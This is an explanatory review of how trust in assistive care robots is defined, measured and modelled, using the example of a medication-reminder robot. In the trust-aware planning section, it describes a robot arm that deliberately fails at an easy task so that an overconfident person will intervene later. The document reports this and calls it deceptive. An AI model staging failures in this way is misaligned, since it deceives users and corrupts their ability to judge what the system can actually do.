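# Trust and personalisation in assistive robots

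## What trust in a care robot means and how robots are fitted to their users

Assistive robots help people with daily tasks, therapy or company. Many of their users are old, ill or disabled, so a robot's mistake can harm them. Researchers in human-robot interaction have long asked what leads a person to trust such a machine and whether the machine deserves that trust. Engineers have begun to build robots that adapt their behaviour to what they learn about each user, and it is still unclear how this affects trust.

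In one of the simplest cases, a small robot on a kitchen counter reminds an eighty-year-old woman to take her blood-pressure tablet at eight each morning. She is the care recipient, the person the robot assists, as distinct from the son who set it up and the nurse who visits. She relies on the robot so that she doesn't have to keep track herself, but she cannot see its schedule, and if the schedule is wrong she may miss a dose or take one twice.

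### Trust and what people do with it

The usual starting point is a definition from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Robot researchers still use this definition, and *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) adopts it word for word. Both conditions matter in the kitchen. If the woman could check every dose against a chart without effort, she would not need to trust the robot, and if the tablet were a sweet, a wrong answer would matter little.

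*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four forms of vulnerability. A person may depend on a robot without knowing how competent it is, tell it private things without knowing where they will end up, stand close to it when it is large and heavy, or (mostly in laboratory games) stake money on it. The reminder robot mainly involves the first. A robot that lifts patients adds physical danger, and one that chats about moods adds the exposure of private information.

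Reliance is what the user does, such as taking a tablet when the robot tells her to, whatever her attitude to the robot. Trust, in Lee and See's account, is an attitude shaped by beliefs about a machine. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Any of these steps can fail. A user who trusts the robot may not take the tablet because she is in the shower when it speaks, and one who doubts it may take the tablet because her son is watching. A review of work with older adults, *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (Gul, Turner and Fuentes, 2025), cites a study whose participants followed a robot's instructions partly out of enthusiasm for taking part in an experiment, and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. Judging their trust by their obedience alone would have overestimated it.

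Acceptance, a still looser term, is a person's willingness to have the robot around and keep using it. It often accompanies trust, but not always. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, describe an experiment in which people's trust ratings for a robot and a smart speaker did not differ significantly, yet after the systems failed, people were more willing to keep using the robot than the speaker.

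Trustworthiness is how far a robot deserves trust, given what it can do and whose interests it serves, whereas trust, reliance and acceptance are facts about the user. A reminder robot could be perfectly punctual and still deserve less trust if its maker earned a commission on every repeat prescription. Psychologists often study *perceived* trustworthiness instead, which is the user's judgement and can be wrong. Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, distinguishes between how trustworthy a partner seems, how willing a person is to be vulnerable to it, and what risks the person then takes.

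### Too much trust and too little

Trust in a robot is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do in the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust encourages misuse, or relying on a machine when one should not, while distrust encourages disuse, or rejecting help that the machine could have given. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

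Disuse can be harder to judge. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) mentions a weapons-carrying robot that arrived in Iraq in 2007 but was never used in the field by soldiers, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. Whether the soldiers trusted the robot too little or had calibrated their trust fairly well depends on how often it moved unexpectedly.

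Trusting a care robot too much or too little can harm the person it cares for. If the woman overtrusts the robot, she may take a second tablet because it prompted her to, even though she remembers taking one. If she distrusts it, she may ignore a correct reminder, or put the robot in a cupboard and lose help she needs to keep living at home. Raising trust is therefore a poor goal by itself, although McKenna and colleagues note that researchers have put considerable effort into it.

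Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust varies with ability; when it is low, a user trusts an excellent robot only slightly more than a mediocre one. Specificity is how far trust is tied to a particular function, or to the machine at a particular time. The woman might be right to trust the robot's clock and to doubt that it can tell whether she has swallowed the tablet, but she can do both only if she judges each function separately.

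### Trusting a tool and trusting a companion

Gul and colleagues use a distinction between performance-based and relation-based trust. Performance-based trust is confidence that the robot will do its task reliably and competently without supervision. Relation-based trust means accepting the robot as a trusted social agent. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a 2026 review, similarly distinguishes competence from warmth, and reports that people trust a robot more when they perceive either. This is a problem in care because warmth is poor evidence of competence. If a robot remembers the names of a woman's grandchildren, she may well trust its drug schedule more, even though she has no more reason to think the schedule is up to date.

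People seem to judge robots especially harshly for failures of competence. In Alarcon's experiments, a breach of trust lowered people's opinion of a robot partner more than their opinion of a human partner, at least when they could attribute the breach to a specific shortcoming. Lapses in ability had a much stronger effect than lapses in benevolence or integrity. The experiments tested teamwork and included no care recipients, so they provide little evidence about how people judge a companion robot they have lived with for a year.

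The balance between the two grounds of trust varies with the type of robot. A socially assistive robot helps through talk, encouragement or company. Pearl, a research robot for older people, gave reminders about medicines and appointments. Paro, a robotic baby seal, responds to touch and sound; people stroke it, but the help it gives is emotional. A physically assistive robot helps by moving objects or touching the user's body. RIBA, which has human-like arms, can move a patient between a bed and a wheelchair, and Hancock and colleagues also discuss robotic wheelchairs and exoskeletons. The vocabulary is not settled, and Gul and colleagues use "socially assistive" as the wider term, which includes robots that give physical help.

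A tablet could also give reminders, but Andriella and colleagues cite healthcare research in which people trusted a physical robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more. However, comparisons of robots with on-screen characters and smart speakers have found no difference in trust ratings. In their 2026 account, Paro is the established companion robot for older people with dementia, while newer projects use robots to deliver cognitive training or motivate people during exercise. Much of the evidence on trust comes from outside such care. Gul and colleagues found that most studies with older adults between 2013 and 2024 took place in laboratories, and that many recruited healthy people without age-related disabilities.

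### What raises and lowers trust

Hancock and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to quantify the causes of trust in robots. They collected 29 empirical studies from 1996 to 2010 and sorted the influences on trust into three groups: robot, person and context. Ten papers supplied correlations and eleven supplied experimental comparisons. A correlation, *r*, measures how closely trust and another factor vary together; by convention, 0.10 is small, 0.25 medium and 0.40 large. The experimental measure, *d*, is the difference in average trust between two groups of participants, in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

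| Influence on trust | Examples | *r* (studies) | *d* (studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, overall | | +0.24 (8) | +0.67 (8) |
| Robot's performance | reliability, failure rate, false alarms | +0.34 (5) | +0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes | human likeness, personality, proximity | +0.03 (5) | +0.47 (8) |
| Context | type of task, teamwork, culture | +0.11 (4) | +0.47 (5) |
| Person | experience, personality, propensity to trust | +0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
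| All factors together | | +0.26 (10) | +0.71 (11) |

These figures suggest that the robot matters most, and that its performance matters more than its looks or manner. For the woman in the kitchen, getting the tablets right would count for more than a friendly face. This reading is reasonable, but there is little data behind it. The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, although their results are close (+0.71 and +0.74). The two methods also give different results for attributes such as human likeness, which look irrelevant in the correlations and fairly important in the experiments. Hancock and colleagues describe the correlation for context as indistinguishable from zero, but the interval they report, +0.02 to +0.20, just excludes zero.

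The estimate for people's characteristics has the weakest support. It comes from two experiments, with effects of +0.01 and −0.88, which are too far apart to average sensibly. Hancock and colleagues attribute the result to a shortage of studies and warn against concluding that people's characteristics do not matter. They also point out that nearly all the trust scores came from asking people once, after a single interaction, which is quite different from living with a robot. Although they wrote mainly with soldiers in mind, at least two of the pooled papers tested assistive robots with older adults.

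Later work has kept the three groups and added detail to them. In a follow-up covering research from January 2011 to June 2020, McKenna and colleagues found that trust rose most consistently in studies where people had to rely on a robot of uncertain competence. That supports the emphasis on performance. But their statistical model comparing the four kinds of vulnerability was not significant, and they had only four studies on disclosing personal information and four on large robots at close quarters. These results therefore do not establish that care recipients worry less about a robot invading their privacy or dropping them than about its competence.

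*Evolving Trust in Robots*, the 2021 update to the original meta-analysis, again found support for the three groups and identified further influences within each. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of how older adults evaluate socially assistive robots, reports that in the update the robot's attributes and performance still had the stronger influence on trust, but the user's personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots now had a significant influence too. The update also added two significant factors, the user's expectations of the robot's performance and satisfaction with the interaction. Because trust depends partly on the user, a single well-made robot may not earn everyone's trust equally, and the same punctual reminder may win over one user and annoy another.

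Context can raise or lower people's trust in a robot, and it can also make that trust misplaced. People under time pressure may over-rely on a robot because they have no chance to assess what it can do, according to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, and a demanding environment may reduce trust because people struggle to follow the robot's actions. A rushed carer on a ward and a retired person at home could therefore trust identical robots to different degrees.

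### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

Writers on robots often use these three words interchangeably. Andriella and colleagues distinguish them by who starts the change, how it happens, and how far-reaching and lasting it is. The reminder robot can show all three.

Customisation is a change that the user specifies directly. The woman, or her son on her behalf, picks a slower voice and sets the reminder for eight o'clock. The settings stay the same until someone changes them. Because a person made the choice, the result is relatively easy to understand. But customisation takes effort, especially for people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill to work through a menu, and in care these may be the people the robot is meant to help.

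Adaptation is a change the robot makes in response to its situation. It speaks louder when the television is on, and turns to face the woman when she moves to the other side of the room. It would do the same for a visitor, since it doesn't need stored information about her to do this, and the change can end when the television goes off. Engineers often produce this behaviour with fixed rules or with models trained on data from many people. Andriella and colleagues point out that these tend to be designed around an average user. A volume rule that works for most people may still fail someone with an unusual pattern of hearing loss.

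Personalisation goes further than adaptation because the robot draws on a user model, its stored and changing picture of one individual. For example, a robot might learn over several weeks that a woman sleeps late and usually ignores its 8:00 reminder, and move the reminder to 8:40, after her breakfast, without being asked. A user model may hold preferences, habits or broader traits such as personality, and the robot may update it during a conversation or between sessions. The model takes time to build, so a new robot with little data may fall back on stereotypes about people of the user's age. A robot that meets someone only once can adapt to them but can hardly personalise in this sense.

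Andriella and colleagues describe these as regions on a continuum, and real robots combine them. For example, the son may set the hours when the robot can speak, the robot may use its records to choose a new time within those hours, and it may ask the woman to approve that time before using it. Asking keeps a person in control of the learning, but it also brings back some of the effort that personalisation was meant to spare her. Most of the ethical worries about personalisation, including privacy and manipulation, start with how much control moves from the user to the machine.

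A robot that fits its user better may also be harder for that user to predict, which is a problem for trust. Gul and colleagues list adaptability among the robot factors that influence trust. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* counts predictability as part of a robot's performance and warns that unpredictable behaviour can severely undermine trust. Both qualities therefore belong to the group of factors with the largest measured effects. Gul and colleagues add that research with older adults has barely explored predictability. Suppose a robot moves a woman's tablet reminder from eight o'clock to twenty to nine because the later time suits her better. She may take more of her tablets as a result, but on the first morning that the robot is silent at eight, she cannot tell whether it has learned her habits or stopped working.

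## How trust in robots is measured

When the reminder robot stays silent at eight o'clock, nobody can see whether the woman's trust in it has fallen. A researcher could ask her, watch what she does at the next reminder, or record how her body reacts. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* lists these as the three usual types of method. Questionnaires are the main method in research with older people, so it is important to know whether the questions make sense to them.

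Falcon, Hu and Rogers (2026) studied twelve adults aged 62 to 81 in *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*. The participants watched and used Stretch, a slim wheeled robot with one arm, while it did two household tasks. They filled in three questionnaires before and after the tasks: the second version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT v2), the Human-Robot Interaction Trust Scale and the Almere model. The researchers then interviewed them about the questions themselves.

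The participants had trouble with words that describe people. "Genuine", "sincere" and "moral" did not fit their idea of what builds trust in a robot, but "reliable", "consistent" and "predictable" did. They also wanted the questions to mention a particular job. Falcon and colleagues conclude that a questionnaire should name the function and the setting when it asks about trust in a robot. Someone might happily let Stretch fetch a towel but not want it near her medicines, and she could not express this in answer to a general question.

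After a break, the participants watched Stretch fail at a task. They disagreed about how much an error would affect their trust, but said the effect would depend on how serious the consequences were and how often errors happened. The researchers only interviewed them at this stage, so the study cannot show whether the failure would have changed scores on any of the three questionnaires. Twelve participants were enough to identify confusing words, but too few to estimate how many older people those words would confuse.

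### How answers become scores

*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) explains why the MDMT consists of adjectives. If a researcher can name the task, a single question of the form "Do you trust X to do Y?" may be enough. But often nobody can list in advance everything the robot might do, so the researcher needs to know what people expect of it more generally. This reasoning fits the Stretch participants' complaint fairly well, since the short question would work for a household robot with two known tasks.

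To build version 2, Ullman asked 92 people to sort 41 trust-related words into their own groups. The groups suggested five dimensions, and the scale has four items for each. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists all 20 items. Two dimensions make up performance trust: Reliable (reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent) and Competent (competent, skilled, capable, meticulous). The other three make up moral trust: Ethical (ethical, principled, moral, has integrity), Transparent (transparent, genuine, sincere, candid) and Benevolent (benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill). "Transparent" here means something close to honest, not that a user can find out what the robot is doing and why.

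The Reliable subscale includes the item "predictable", so a robot that becomes harder to predict as it learns its user's habits can score lower on that subscale even while it becomes more useful.

In the instruction sheet for the first version, *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019), respondents rate each word from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very"), or tick "Does Not Fit", which counts as a missing answer. Each subscale score is the average of its items, and each of the two broader scores is the average of all the items in its subscales. Malle and Ullman have found that ten items, two per subscale, work well for measuring trust repeatedly.

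Here is an invented sheet of that length for two users of the same reminder robot, Ann and Ben.

| Subscale | Items | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | reliable, predictable | 7, 6 (average 6.5) | 2, 3 (average 2.5) |
| Competent | competent, capable | 6, 7 (average 6.5) | 3, 2 (average 2.5) |
| Ethical | ethical, has integrity | 1, 2 (average 1.5) | 5, 5 (average 5.0) |
| Transparent | transparent, sincere | 4, Does Not Fit (average 4.0) | 4, 5 (average 4.5) |
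| Benevolent | benevolent, kind | 1, 2 (average 1.5) | 5, 6 (average 5.5) |
| **Performance trust** | first four items | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| **Moral trust** | last six items | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| **All answered items** | | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Ann's nine answers add up to 36 and Ben's ten to 40, so both average 4.0. Yet Ann thinks the robot is punctual and doubts that it has her interests at heart, while Ben finds it kind and expects it to get the time wrong. Ben may enjoy its company but ignore its reminders, and Ann may take every tablet on time but refuse to tell it anything private. Reporting only the overall average would make them look like the same kind of user. Ann also left "sincere" blank. If the form had forced her to rate it and she had put 0 to mean that the word does not apply to a machine, her average would have dropped to 3.6.

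Dropping the moral items in response to the Stretch participants would leave only the eight performance items, which don't measure whose interests the robot serves. A robot whose maker earns a commission on prescriptions could score perfectly on all eight. A plainer question, such as whether the user thinks the company would put her health before its sales, might capture this without requiring her to judge whether a robot is sincere.

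It is doubtful that people judge robots on five separate dimensions. Malle and Ullman report that subscale scores are often correlated above 0.50, and that statistical analysis of ratings usually finds only two factors. People may make finer distinctions when sorting words than when judging robots. However, Ullman found that each subscale responded to its own kind of information. For example, information about kindness changed the Benevolent ratings most. Ullman and Malle had earlier reported evidence, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), that the four dimensions of version 1 could be distinguished, using data from 798 people across 32 conditions. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports a live experiment with 14 usable participants, in which moral trust fell significantly after the robot let people down but performance trust did not, so at least the two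 broad scores can change independently.

*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects to how researchers validated the MDMT. They gave people a sentence describing a robot's behaviour, then new information, and checked whether the ratings changed. This shows that the scale is sensitive to descriptions, but it does not show that the scale works for a person with a robot in the room. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), an independent checklist, credits the published account of version 2 with only 3 of 13 recommended steps. Much of the missing detail is in Ullman's doctoral thesis, so the low score partly reflects where the evidence is reported, not only its quality.

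In the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, respondents estimate percentages, as in "What percent of the time was the robot reliable". The score, from 0 to 100, is the average of their answers, with items about faults reversed. A short form has 14 items. In the Trust in Industrial Human-Robot Collaboration scale, respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". Agreeing with this statement lowers the trust score. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), which used both scales, describes the first as measuring a considered judgement of performance and the second as measuring something closer to a bodily response during the encounter.

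A patient could score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, she may know that a lifting robot has never dropped anyone but still tense up when its arms approach. The sample item from the industrial scale is meaningless for a reminder robot that never moves.

In the same experiment, the industrial scale had an internal consistency of 0.95, where 1 means that people answer all the items alike. That is very high, but it doesn't show that the scale measures trust, because a set of questions about nervousness could score just as high.

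### What studies with older adults have measured

Gul and colleagues' November 2025 review shows little agreement among researchers about which of these instruments to use. The review narrowed 3,922 papers from 2013 to 2024 down to 47 on older adults' trust in assistive robots. Of these, 24 used validated questionnaires, 18 used questions the researchers had written for their own studies, and two used machine learning.

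Many of the validated questionnaires measure acceptance and treat trust as a small part of it. The Almere model, which the Stretch participants also filled in, is among the most common. Gul and colleagues describe a version with 39 items on ten topics, in which the trust item is "I would trust the robot if it gave me advice". Because acceptance and trust can differ, results from such studies are weaker evidence about trust than their titles suggest. Timing is also a weakness, because seeing a change requires giving the same questionnaire at least once before and once after people meet the robot. Five of the 24 studies did this, while fourteen gave their questionnaire only afterwards.

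Of the 47 papers, 23 used real robots, 13 used pictures, videos or simulations, and 11 used no robot. The Stretch participants said that direct experience was critical to their trust, so answers about a robot in a photograph may be closer to a first impression. Laboratories were the most common setting, at almost 49% of studies, slightly under the majority implied by "mostly" in the review's abstract. About 11% of studies took place in homes. Sample sizes ranged from 4 to 1,149.

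Gul and colleagues argue that findings from healthy people in laboratories may not hold for people with impairments at home. In their discussion, they describe the participants in the selected studies as healthy older adults with no age-related disabilities, but their list of studies contradicts this. In one study, a robot guided people with dementia through making a cup of tea. Another study used interviews with pre-frail people living alone, and a third recruited people with high blood pressure. Some samples were young, with average ages of 24 and 26. The review's more cautious statement, that many studies focused on healthy older adults, is safer.

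The worry is reasonable, but the review doesn't test it by comparing trust between healthy and impaired users. Researchers have studied people with greater needs. In *Older Adults' Perceptions of Supporting Factors of Trust*, Stuck and Rogers asked older adults who already had caregivers what would help them trust a robot in that role. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, Olatunji, Shim and colleagues worked with twelve people aged 60 to 97 on what a Stretch robot should be able to do for them. But neither study was designed to compare these groups with healthy people, so they don't show whether impairment raises or lowers trust.

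There is a stronger case that the usual measurements could change, even if the person's trust were identical to a healthy person's. Someone with memory loss may not recall what the robot did an hour ago, and Gul and colleagues cite research that found mixed accuracy in older adults' self-reports. Someone with weak hands may leave the robot alone because she cannot reach the stop button.

Gul and colleagues propose a framework called SOTA-HRI (Subjective Objective Trust Assessment) to reduce the dependence on questionnaires. It would combine questionnaire answers with behavioural and physiological measures from the same interaction into one assessment. The behavioural measures are response time, the number of smooth exchanges, how often the person interrupts or takes over, and how far away they stand. The physiological measures are heart rate, skin conductance, pupil size and brain activity.

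Combining methods is sensible, but several of these measures capture the wrong thing. The framework defines response time as how long the *robot* takes to answer a question. Response time and the number of smooth exchanges may well influence trust, but both describe the robot's performance at least as much as the user's attitude. The evidence cited for pupil size comes from a study in which people trusted partners whose pupils were dilating, so it concerns the pupils of the person being trusted rather than those of the person trusting. The framework also doesn't specify what to do when the measures disagree, as they often do.

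### Reading trust from behaviour

Researchers using behavioural measures infer trust from how a person relies on the robot. They observe whether she delegates a task or does it herself, lets the robot continue or steps in, and follows its advice or ignores it. These measures are attractive because she does not have to describe her attitude and her choices can have real consequences.

Whether people appear to trust a robot more than a human can depend on the measure used, even in a simple experiment. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people worked online with a partner introduced as a robot, an AI or a human. They relied on the robot in 28% of cases and on the human in 22%, but gave the human the higher trust rating during the task (3.66 against 3.30). Afterwards, they gave the robot the higher score on the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust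 (3.87 against 3.31). These differences are small compared with the variation between people, so they do not establish that people trusted the robot more.

Compliance, or following the robot's instructions, is especially hard to interpret. Gul and colleagues describe an experiment with the humanoid robot Pepper in which people had limited time to escape from a room. The researchers recorded whether each person followed Pepper's directions and counted compliance as trust. But a person with little time and no better idea might follow directions from almost any source. Others may comply to be polite to the researcher who invited them, or because they see the robot as acting for the researchers and assume that a university would not let it mislead them.

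In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) draw on sociology to argue that trust between people involves mutual obligations and the possibility of betrayal. A robot can break down but cannot betray its user, so experiments that claim to measure trust may be measuring reliance on a tool. This disagreement is partly about definitions, because Lee and See's definition of trust requires only uncertainty and vulnerability, and a patient held by a robot experiences both. Their more practical point is that robot research almost entirely ignores people's differing levels of trust in the companies and hospitals that build and deploy robots. For example, a woman who takes her tablet when a robot prompts her may be trusting the nurse who recommended the robot.

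An experimenter can separate some of these explanations by having the robot give both good and bad advice. If people follow the good advice and reject the bad, they are probably not complying out of politeness. If they follow both equally, the experimenter can learn very little from their compliance about whether they have judged the robot at all.

Leaving a robot alone is also an ambiguous sign of trust. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) had people track a moving target while supervising a robot that collected objects. The robot could collect an object by itself or ask for help, and the supervisor could rely on it or interrupt. The researchers modelled trust and engagement together, which is wise, since a busy supervisor may let the robot carry on only because she is looking elsewhere. Care staff on a short-handed ward have to divide their attention in much the same way.

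How close people stay to a robot is a subtler measure of trust. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), 24 healthy older adults walked ten metres beside a robot without contact, holding its wrist, linking arms with it or resting a forearm on it. The researchers assumed that people who stayed closer trusted the robot more. That may be reasonable when people choose where to walk, but linking arms forces them to stay close. Differences in distance between the four ways of walking would therefore partly reflect the type of contact rather than trust.

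### Signals from the body

Researchers can take physiological measures continuously without interrupting the person. When someone is aroused, sweat makes their skin conduct electricity slightly better, and the heart responds to stress. Gaze can show how closely a person is monitoring the robot, which in theory they do less as they grow more confident. None of these signals is specific to trust. Skin conductance might rise because the robot is frightening or delightful, or because the task is hard. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* notes that older adults' heartbeats vary less than younger people's, so a threshold based on data from students could give misleading results for older adults.

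Machine learning can find patterns across several signals at once. In *PPTP*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people aged 18 to 32 to build structures from ten blocks, taking turns with an autonomous robot arm. Sensors recorded heart, skin and muscle activity. After each block, participants answered the four questions in Muir's questionnaire: how predictable the robot is, how far they can count on it, whether it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. The researchers treated these answers as the true measure of trust and trained a model to reproduce them from the sensor signals and the structure's stability.

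The model classified trust as low, medium or high with 81.1% accuracy, and into seven levels with 74.3% accuracy. Part of this accuracy came from the state of the blocks, since the stability measure alone reached 73.1% on three levels. The body signals alone reached 78.5%.

It is less clear what the signals measured. The experiment had three levels of difficulty, and trust was highest in the hardest condition, where the participants saw the blocks only through inverted camera images. Mental effort followed the same pattern. A model that detected effort from sweat and heartbeat could therefore have predicted trust well in this task, but would fail in a home where hard moments make people trust the robot less. Questionnaire answers were also treated as the true level of trust, so any flaws in the questionnaire carry over to the model.

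Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, measured trust through movement instead. A robot arm poured salt, which the 14 participants believed to be hazardous chemicals, into a beaker each of them held. It did this 16 times per person, varying its speed, its distance and the height of its arm. After each new motion, participants chose between it and their favourite so far. A model predicted these choices with 84.07% accuracy from differences in reaction time, head direction, body movement, how well the person's hand speed matched the robot's, and the smoothness and curvature of the robot's path.

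This is the accuracy of guessing which of two motions a person preferred, and a participant could prefer one without trusting either. The dataset was also small. Fourteen people made 15 choices each, giving 210 samples, and the researchers added 630 synthetic ones, labelled according to the nearest real samples. The paper describes this step before the division into training and test data. If the work was done in that order, some of the test samples were synthetic and resembled the training data by construction, and the accuracy on new people could be noticeably lower. The participants were healthy students and staff of a research institute, with an average age of 29.

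Still, two findings are relevant to robots that adapt to their users. Smoother motion, which Campagna and colleagues treat as more predictable, did not consistently increase trust, possibly because people preferred quick and direct movements. The same behaviour also meant different things in different people. One participant paid more attention to the task when he or she preferred the robot's new motion, while another paid less. A robot that applied the same rule to both would misjudge one of them, so robots may need to personalise their estimates of trust.

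### Inferring trust from interventions

The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), introduced by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek in 2015, estimates a person's trust in a robot while the robot is in use. It was developed for people who supervise a robot and can take over its controls. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes how it works. In Xu's experiments, the robot followed landscape boundaries such as coastlines, and the supervisor could steer whenever it went wrong.

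The model treats trust as a hidden number between 0 (complete distrust) and 1 (absolute trust). It never observes this number directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible value and revises the probabilities every few seconds. Each revision has two steps. First the model predicts where trust is heading from the robot's recent performance:

expected trust = previous trust + *a* + *b* × performance + *c* × change in performance

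The constants *a*, *b* and *c* differ from user to user. The model then compares its prediction with what the supervisor did. For each level of trust, it calculates how likely she would be to intervene, given her general tendency to do so, any recent drop in trust, and outside reasons for taking over, such as wanting the robot to follow a different boundary. It raises the probability of the trust levels that make her action likely and lowers the probability of the others.

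A simplified example with invented numbers shows the second step. Suppose a supervisor takes over in 10% of time periods when her trust is high and 50% when it is low, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to both. If she takes over, the probability that her trust is low rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. But suppose the robot's calculation also takes into account that she wanted to change its target, and that in this situation she would take over 80% of the time with high trust and 90% with low. The probability of low trust is then 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, so the takeover barely changes the robot's initial estimate.

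When trust is measured by how people intervene, it is essential to recognise when they intervene for reasons other than distrust, which would be harder in a home than over a coastline. For example, a man may stop a robot from clearing his cup because he distrusts its grip, or because he hasn't finished his tea.

OPTIMo can also use direct reports of trust when they are available. Supervisors could press a button to report that their trust had risen or fallen, and they occasionally rated it on a scale. These reports matter because behaviour can stay the same while trust changes. When Xu's participants repeated a scenario, they intervened about as often as before, but their trust ratings differed significantly. People pressed the buttons by mistake often enough that Xu made the model allow for misclicks.

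Xu trains a separate copy of OPTIMo on each person's early interactions. The resulting user model includes how readily that person intervenes and how quickly their trust changes. An older person who rarely intervenes, or physically cannot, would give the model very little data to learn from.

### Planning with an estimate of trust

A robot that has estimated a person's trust can use the estimate to decide what to do. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) treats this as a separate line of research from inferring trust. For example, in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm clears a table that holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, a person can let it continue or pick up the object herself.

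The team earns points when the robot succeeds: 1 for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if the glass breaks, but none for a dropped bottle. If the person steps in, the team scores zero for that object. The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing a sequence of actions when something important is hidden, in this case the person's trust. It predicts how each action might change her trust and how that would affect her later decisions to step in, then chooses the sequence that should earn the most points in total.

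Chen and colleagues collected usable data from 222 people online to teach the robot how people respond. Participants watched videos of the arm and answered Muir's questions after each object. The robot's plan starts with the bottles, where people have little reason to interfere, and leaves the glass until estimated trust is high enough. A robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first, because it was worth the most, and people with little trust stopped it. In tests with 201 people online and 20 with a real arm, the trust-aware plan led to significantly fewer interventions.

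The points also show why a higher trust score is not evidence of calibrated trust. If the robot succeeds with the glass 90% of the time, letting it try earns an average of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points, and stepping in earns none. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, letting it try loses an average of 1.8 points. The break-even success rate is 75%. A person who gives the robot top marks and never interferes is right to do so in the first case and overtrusts it in the second, but her questionnaire answers are the same in both. To test calibration, a researcher has to record how often the robot succeeds at that task and check whether people's trust and reliance change when its success rate does. Few care tasks have a points table, but anyone evaluating a reminder robot could at least compare its log of correct and missed reminders with the percentage that the user reports.

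Chen and colleagues' planner is designed to maximise points rather than trust, so the robot sometimes fails on purpose. When it is likely to drop the glass and the person seems too confident in it, it may deliberately fail with a bottle so that the person will step in when it reaches for the glass. The failure carries no penalty and may prevent a breakage. The researchers assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them deliberately, but a staged failure is deceptive. Someone who found out might stop treating any of the robot's mistakes as honest information about what it can do.

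This method was used partly because the robot arm could not speak. A care robot that can talk could warn its user that it often drops glasses. That would also avoid a problem with predictability. A robot that plans around an estimate of trust may clear the same table in a different order for two people, or for one person on two days, and users cannot see the estimate behind the difference.

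## A robot that makes a medication error

*Friendly but Faulty* (Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study of whether a friendly manner would protect people's trust in a robot that made a mistake about their health. In a laboratory at the University of Plymouth furnished as a living room, a small humanoid robot called NAO told older people which of two pills to take, and for some of them it chose the wrong one.

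Seventeen people took part, with an average age of 73, though two were between 40 and 60. Each sat across a table from the robot, with a blue daytime supplement and a red night-time one in labelled, transparent cups on the table. The researchers had explained which was which and told everyone not to swallow either pill. In the error conditions, NAO said it was time for the daytime supplement, pointed to the red pill and asked whether that was clear. It then apologised and told the person to take the blue one.

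The robot's manner was either warm or cold. The warm version offered a handshake, commented on the person's mood, and apologised with a hand on its chest and a slight bow. The cold version skipped the handshake and the comment, and apologised briefly without the gestures. Afterwards, participants rated six statements, such as "I can trust the robot", from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the answers.

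| Robot's manner | Conduct | People | Mean trust | Median trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | No error | 3 | 4.11 | 3.83 |
| Cold | No error | 4 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| Warm | Error | 4 | 3.12 | 3.08 |
| Cold | Error | 6 | 3.11 | 3.33 |

Two of the researchers, Masala and Giorgi (2025), later summarised these results in *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, a review of robotics in elder care. The original paper supports only part of their summary, which says that older adults liked the robot's benevolence and touch, but that these qualities did not make up for the error, which significantly reduced trust.

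The two faulty robots had almost the same average score, which fits the claim that warmth failed to make up for the error. But this compares only four people with six, and their answers varied enough that the true difference could be more than a point in either direction, on a scale four points wide.

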